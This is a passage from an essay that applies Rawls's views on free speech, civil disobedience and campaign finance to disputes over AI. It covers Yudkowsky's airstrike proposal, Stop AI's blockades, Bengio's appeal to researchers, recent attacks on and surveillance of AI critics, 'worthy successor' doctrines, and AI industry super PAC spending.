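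Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for two decades that superintelligence could kill everyone, called in *Time* in March 2023 for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a large computing cluster, other states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" and accept some risk of nuclear war.

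Yudkowsky wants governments to enforce an agreement by force, and does not ask his readers to attack anything. Arguing for this is like arguing for any other war. A strike on a nuclear power might kill millions, but voters can't weigh that danger unless they hear the proposal and its critics. Rawls made the same point about proposals for unilateral disarmament.

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) rejects the terms of this debate. He argues that talk of superintelligence makes the people building it look like humanity's indispensable guardians and distracts from present harms, such as the algorithmic surveillance of warehouse workers. A government that allowed only the "responsible" side of the argument would probably silence him too.

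Stop AI, a small group in San Francisco, defends breaking the law. Its members have repeatedly blocked OpenAI's front door and the road outside. In November 2025 the group described these blockades as a nonviolent effort to slow OpenAI's attempted murder of everyone on Earth. Andreessen and Stop AI each accuse the other side of something like murder. If a government could silence the side it considered deadlier, a later government that disagreed could silence the other.

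In section 55 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls defines civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of the law, usually meant to change a law or policy. He expects protesters to accept the legal consequences, though he thinks courts should sometimes reduce the penalty. He reserves civil disobedience for clear and substantial injustice, normally after ordinary appeals to the majority have failed. Stop AI would have trouble showing that such appeals have failed while states are passing AI laws and a ban is before Congress.

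Police may arrest people who block a door, whatever their reasons. But someone who writes that others ought to join them is advocating lawbreaking, which *Brandenburg* protects as long as it is not incitement. An organiser at the door who shouts to the crowd to sit down and block it now could lose that protection. An organiser who urges people carrying petrol to burn the building would lose it.

### Bengio's appeal and Debs's speech

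In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Yoshua Bengio asks researchers who truly prioritise safety to leave those companies. He asks for nothing illegal, but his appeal resembles the speech for which Eugene Debs was sentenced to ten years in prison. Bengio addresses "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He says that he is not judging those who stay, and that they have information and resources the public lacks, but he thinks safety work inside the companies is not slowing a dangerous race enough. He would also like to hire some of them at LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build safer AI, which he says lacks time "and people like you".

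The Supreme Court upheld Debs's sentence because the natural and intended effect of his speech would be to obstruct recruiting. If Congress made it a crime to obstruct recruiting for AI projects that the president had declared vital to national defence, a jury could, by Justice Holmes's reasoning, convict Bengio more easily than Debs. Debs praised comrades who had helped a man avoid draft registration, but Bengio directly asks his readers to leave, and many of them learned their field from his work.

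Under *Brandenburg* the prosecution would fail, because resigning from a job is legal. If Congress went further and drafted AI researchers, the letter would advocate lawbreaking, but its readers would still have weeks to think about it and their employers weeks to respond. The constitutional-crisis test would also protect him, because a shortage of researchers does not stop Congress from meeting or the courts from sitting, even in an arms race.

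Bengio's advice may be bad, because if the most careful people leave, less careful ones will train the next model, and everyone may be in more danger. But researchers can only weigh that risk if Bengio and his critics are both free to speak. Some who have left have found other ways to work on the problem. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) says that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, and that he is moving to METR, an outside evaluator.

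The companies might complain that such appeals cost them money. White merchants in Mississippi made this complaint about a boycott by Black customers. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Supreme Court held that the boycott's organisers did not have to pay for losses caused by its nonviolent activities.

### Attacks and threats

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco and set an outside gate on fire. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors say a 20-year-old man from Texas did it and then went to OpenAI's headquarters, where he told guards he wanted to burn down the building and kill everyone inside. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that he was carrying a document with the names and addresses of AI executives. Local News Matters (2026) reports that the document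 also allegedly asked others to join him.

He pleaded not guilty to charges that include attempted murder. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis and accuses prosecutors of inflating a vandalism case to win a billionaire's support (Bloomberg Government, *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*).

Four days before that attack, somebody fired 13 bullets at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre. Investigators reportedly found a note that read "No Data Centers". Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* rightly cautions that two incidents do not prove that a unified movement exists.

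Threats have been more common than attacks. On 15 April a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that an executive was "going to be killed", as Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026) report in *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*. The police made no arrest. The same month, another man allegedly posted a threat to torture the children of Anthropic's employees. The state can punish such a threat without proving incitement. Under *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), it is enough that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take his words as a threat of violence.

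The man accused of attacking Altman's house had written about "our impending extinction", according to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026). A rule that punished people who warn of extinction for what a disturbed reader might do could also have applied to Altman, who signed the 2023 declaration on extinction risk. Prosecutors don't need such a rule, because they can try the suspect for throwing the bomb and use his writings as evidence of his motive.

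Campaigners can sometimes spot a dangerous person before the police do. In November 2025 Stop AI said that one of its founders had assaulted a fellow member and renounced nonviolence. The group expelled him and warned the police that he might be a danger to people at AI companies. OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors. If the authorities had driven Stop AI underground because of its blockades, its members would have been less likely to call the police.

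### Did the response reach lawful advocacy?

Officials have mostly responded to the violence itself. According to NTD's *Man Charged After Molotov Cocktail Attack on OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's Home*, US attorney Craig Missakian said he would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed it was meant to change public policy or coerce officials. Peaceful campaigners also want to change public policy, but the federal definition of domestic terrorism also requires a crime that endangers human life.

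Intelligence gathering has come closer to covering lawful advocacy. MLXIO's *AI Hatred Sparks New Threat Label* describes more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports, obtained by WIRED, in which federal and regional agencies develop a category called "anti-tech extremism". It raises the question of whether the agencies can distinguish violent people from lawful protesters and angry workers.

Companies are also watching activists. Anthropic advertised for someone to run a security intelligence programme and listed "activism" among the global threats to track, along with terrorism and crime. The American Prospect found the same word in another Anthropic advertisement. A company whose employees have received death threats has good reason to watch for more, and reading public posts restricts nobody. The risk is greater when the company passes names to the police. A legal expert quoted in Common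 Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* fears that unpopular AI companies will report people whom the police should leave alone.

In 2025, while fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it. A sheriff's deputy delivered one subpoena to the home of Nathan Calvin, the critic who also challenged Amodei over Anthropic's strategy. Calvin said OpenAI had demanded his private messages about California's AI safety bill. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind its critics. That was a fair question for the lawsuit, but messages to legislators about a bill seem to have little to do with it.

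Unlike the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic, none of these steps punished anyone for an opinion about AI. But surveillance can discourage people from speaking even if no punishment follows, and American law offers them little help. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court held that political activists could not sue the army merely because its surveillance chilled their speech.

Anger about AI may also be a warning of the kind Rawls saw in revolutionary talk. *Beyond Misuse*, an article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, argues that AI is creating conditions historically associated with the start of political violence, partly by reordering labour markets. Researchers cited in AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change* warn that mass surveillance of peaceful protesters could push more people towards violence. Agencies would do better to open files on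 people for making threats or buying explosives than for belonging to groups that oppose data centres.

### A creed that accepts humanity's replacement

A doctrine that welcomes humanity's replacement may or may not be intolerant, depending on how its followers want the replacement to happen. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Robot* (1999), called future machines our "mind children" and thought people should "bow out when we can no longer contribute". Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award, argued in his 2023 talk "AI Succession" that people should prepare for the handover instead of resisting it. If everyone bowed out willingly, for example by choosing to have no children, nobody would lose a liberty.

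Daniel Faggella, an AI analyst and writer, hopes for a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it run the government. Giving a machine that power would affect political liberty even if most people agreed to it. Rawls holds that the basic liberties are inalienable, so citizens can't sign them away, and even an overwhelming and lasting majority can't justly take them from everyone. If 90% of voters put a machine permanently in charge, the other 10% would lose their political liberty unjustly, and so would anyone in the majority who later changed their mind.

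Someone who would impose such a government is therefore intolerant in Rawls's sense, as is a developer who would secretly build humanity's replacement after voters had forbidden it. Sutton has asked why we would want to keep greater beings subservient. His question might give us a reason to grant machines liberties one day, but it doesn't justify taking liberties away from anyone else.

People may hold and preach even the intolerant versions of this doctrine, just as Rawls's imagined sect may preach its own. Any danger comes from what a few believers can build, which legislators can regulate without asking what anyone believes. Suppressing the doctrine would also make it harder to judge the people who hold it. Musk was free to post that humanity might be a "biological bootloader", so voters know he said it.

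### Rawls's three conditions on political spending

Andreessen has written manifestos, and his firm also backs super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026) reports in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that the industry's committees want to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them.

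Rawls would let a legislature regulate such spending without a constitutional crisis, because it can do so without restricting what anyone says. His aim is to protect the fair value of the political liberties, so that wealth does not decide who can influence politics. In part XII of his 1981 lecture, he sets three conditions:

1. The rules may not restrict the content of speech or favour any political doctrine. Rawls compares them to "rules of order for elections".
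2. They may not impose an undue burden on any political group. Rawls thinks the rich can bear a ban on large contributions, but that a ban on political speech in certain public places might unduly burden poor groups, who cannot afford other ways to be heard.
3. They must be rationally designed to achieve fair value. A rule becomes unreasonable once people know of an available alternative that works equally well and restricts considerably less.

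### The AI industry's committees

Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs, started in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president and investors. Public First started months later to counter it and says it supports tighter regulation. Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic has also given millions of dollars to a related nonprofit, on the condition that none of it be spent on elections.

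Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress who had written an AI regulation bill in New York's legislature and who lost in June. About 6,100 citizens would each have to give a candidate the legal maximum of $3,500 to match the $21.3 million.

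Leading the Future had spent another $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). This brings the two networks' total to at least $58 million. Leading the Future also reported $34 million in hand. Super PACs on both sides have spent money in state elections too, according to Chenoweth's *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (2026).

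This money does not seem to have won the industry much goodwill. Only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending went to contested general-election races, and observers told Sledge that the industry had noticed how unpopular it was. Bores said the spending on his race had helped to "elevate the issue of AI". So his defeat alone doesn't prove that money decides elections. But fair value concerns people's chances of being heard, and both networks depend heavily on people with a stake in a leading AI company. Voters who want the Sanders ban have no comparable backer in this contest.

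A law that stopped AI companies from paying for advertisements against regulation would fail Rawls's first condition, because it would restrict only one side's speech. A $5,000 cap on anyone's yearly gifts to a super PAC would pass. It would bind Amodei as much as OpenAI's president, and it would not affect most members of a group like Stop AI. But a ban on demonstrations near AI companies' offices would mainly burden such groups, so it would probably fail the second condition even though it applied to everyone.

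The third condition requires considering milder measures, such as disclosure. Disclosure tells voters who is paying, but it does not make influence more equal, and donors can obscure where the money comes from. Bot Mutiny reports that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog says this broke the disclosure rules.

Public matching funds restrict nobody. New York City gives candidates for city office eight dollars for each dollar of a small donation, so a $50 gift is worth $450. Under the same scheme, a candidate for Congress would still need about 47,000 such gifts to equal what the two networks spent on the Bores race. Matching would help, but it is unlikely to work as well as a cap when a few donors can give millions.

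Even with a cap on donations, Musk, who also owns the social network X, could promote a candidate to millions of people without donating anything. A cap might therefore shift influence from rich donors to the owners of media companies, and Rawls does not say in his lecture how to prevent that.

### What American law allows

In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld limits on donations to candidates but struck down limits on spending. It called restricting some people's speech to strengthen the relative voice of others "wholly foreign to the First Amendment". In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), it allowed companies to spend unlimited amounts on elections, provided they act independently of candidates. Two months later, an appeals court removed the limits on donations to groups that only spend independently, which made super PACs possible. In 2024, about three-quarters of Maine's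 voters approved a $5,000 cap on such donations, and a federal judge blocked it the following July. Legislatures can still require disclosure and provide matching funds.

Rawls called *Buckley* "profoundly dismaying". He pointed out that the Court had already said, in a 1964 case about electoral districts, that each citizen must have an equally effective voice in choosing legislators. He therefore found it odd that the Court treated the same aim as illegitimate in a campaign finance law. He compared the decision to early twentieth-century rulings that struck down labour laws in the name of freedom of contract, as if workers and employers bargained as equals.

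The Court reasonably worried about the law in *Buckley*, because its $1,000 annual limit on independent spending for or against a candidate would not have paid for a quarter-page advertisement in a big-city newspaper. Rawls conceded that the rules would "quite possibly have been ineffective", but thought Congress was entitled to try them. He seems right that equal influence is a legitimate aim. But the legislators who set the limits are also candidates, and a low limit can protect them from little-known challengers. Judges should therefore check whether a limit allows enough spending for challengers to become known.
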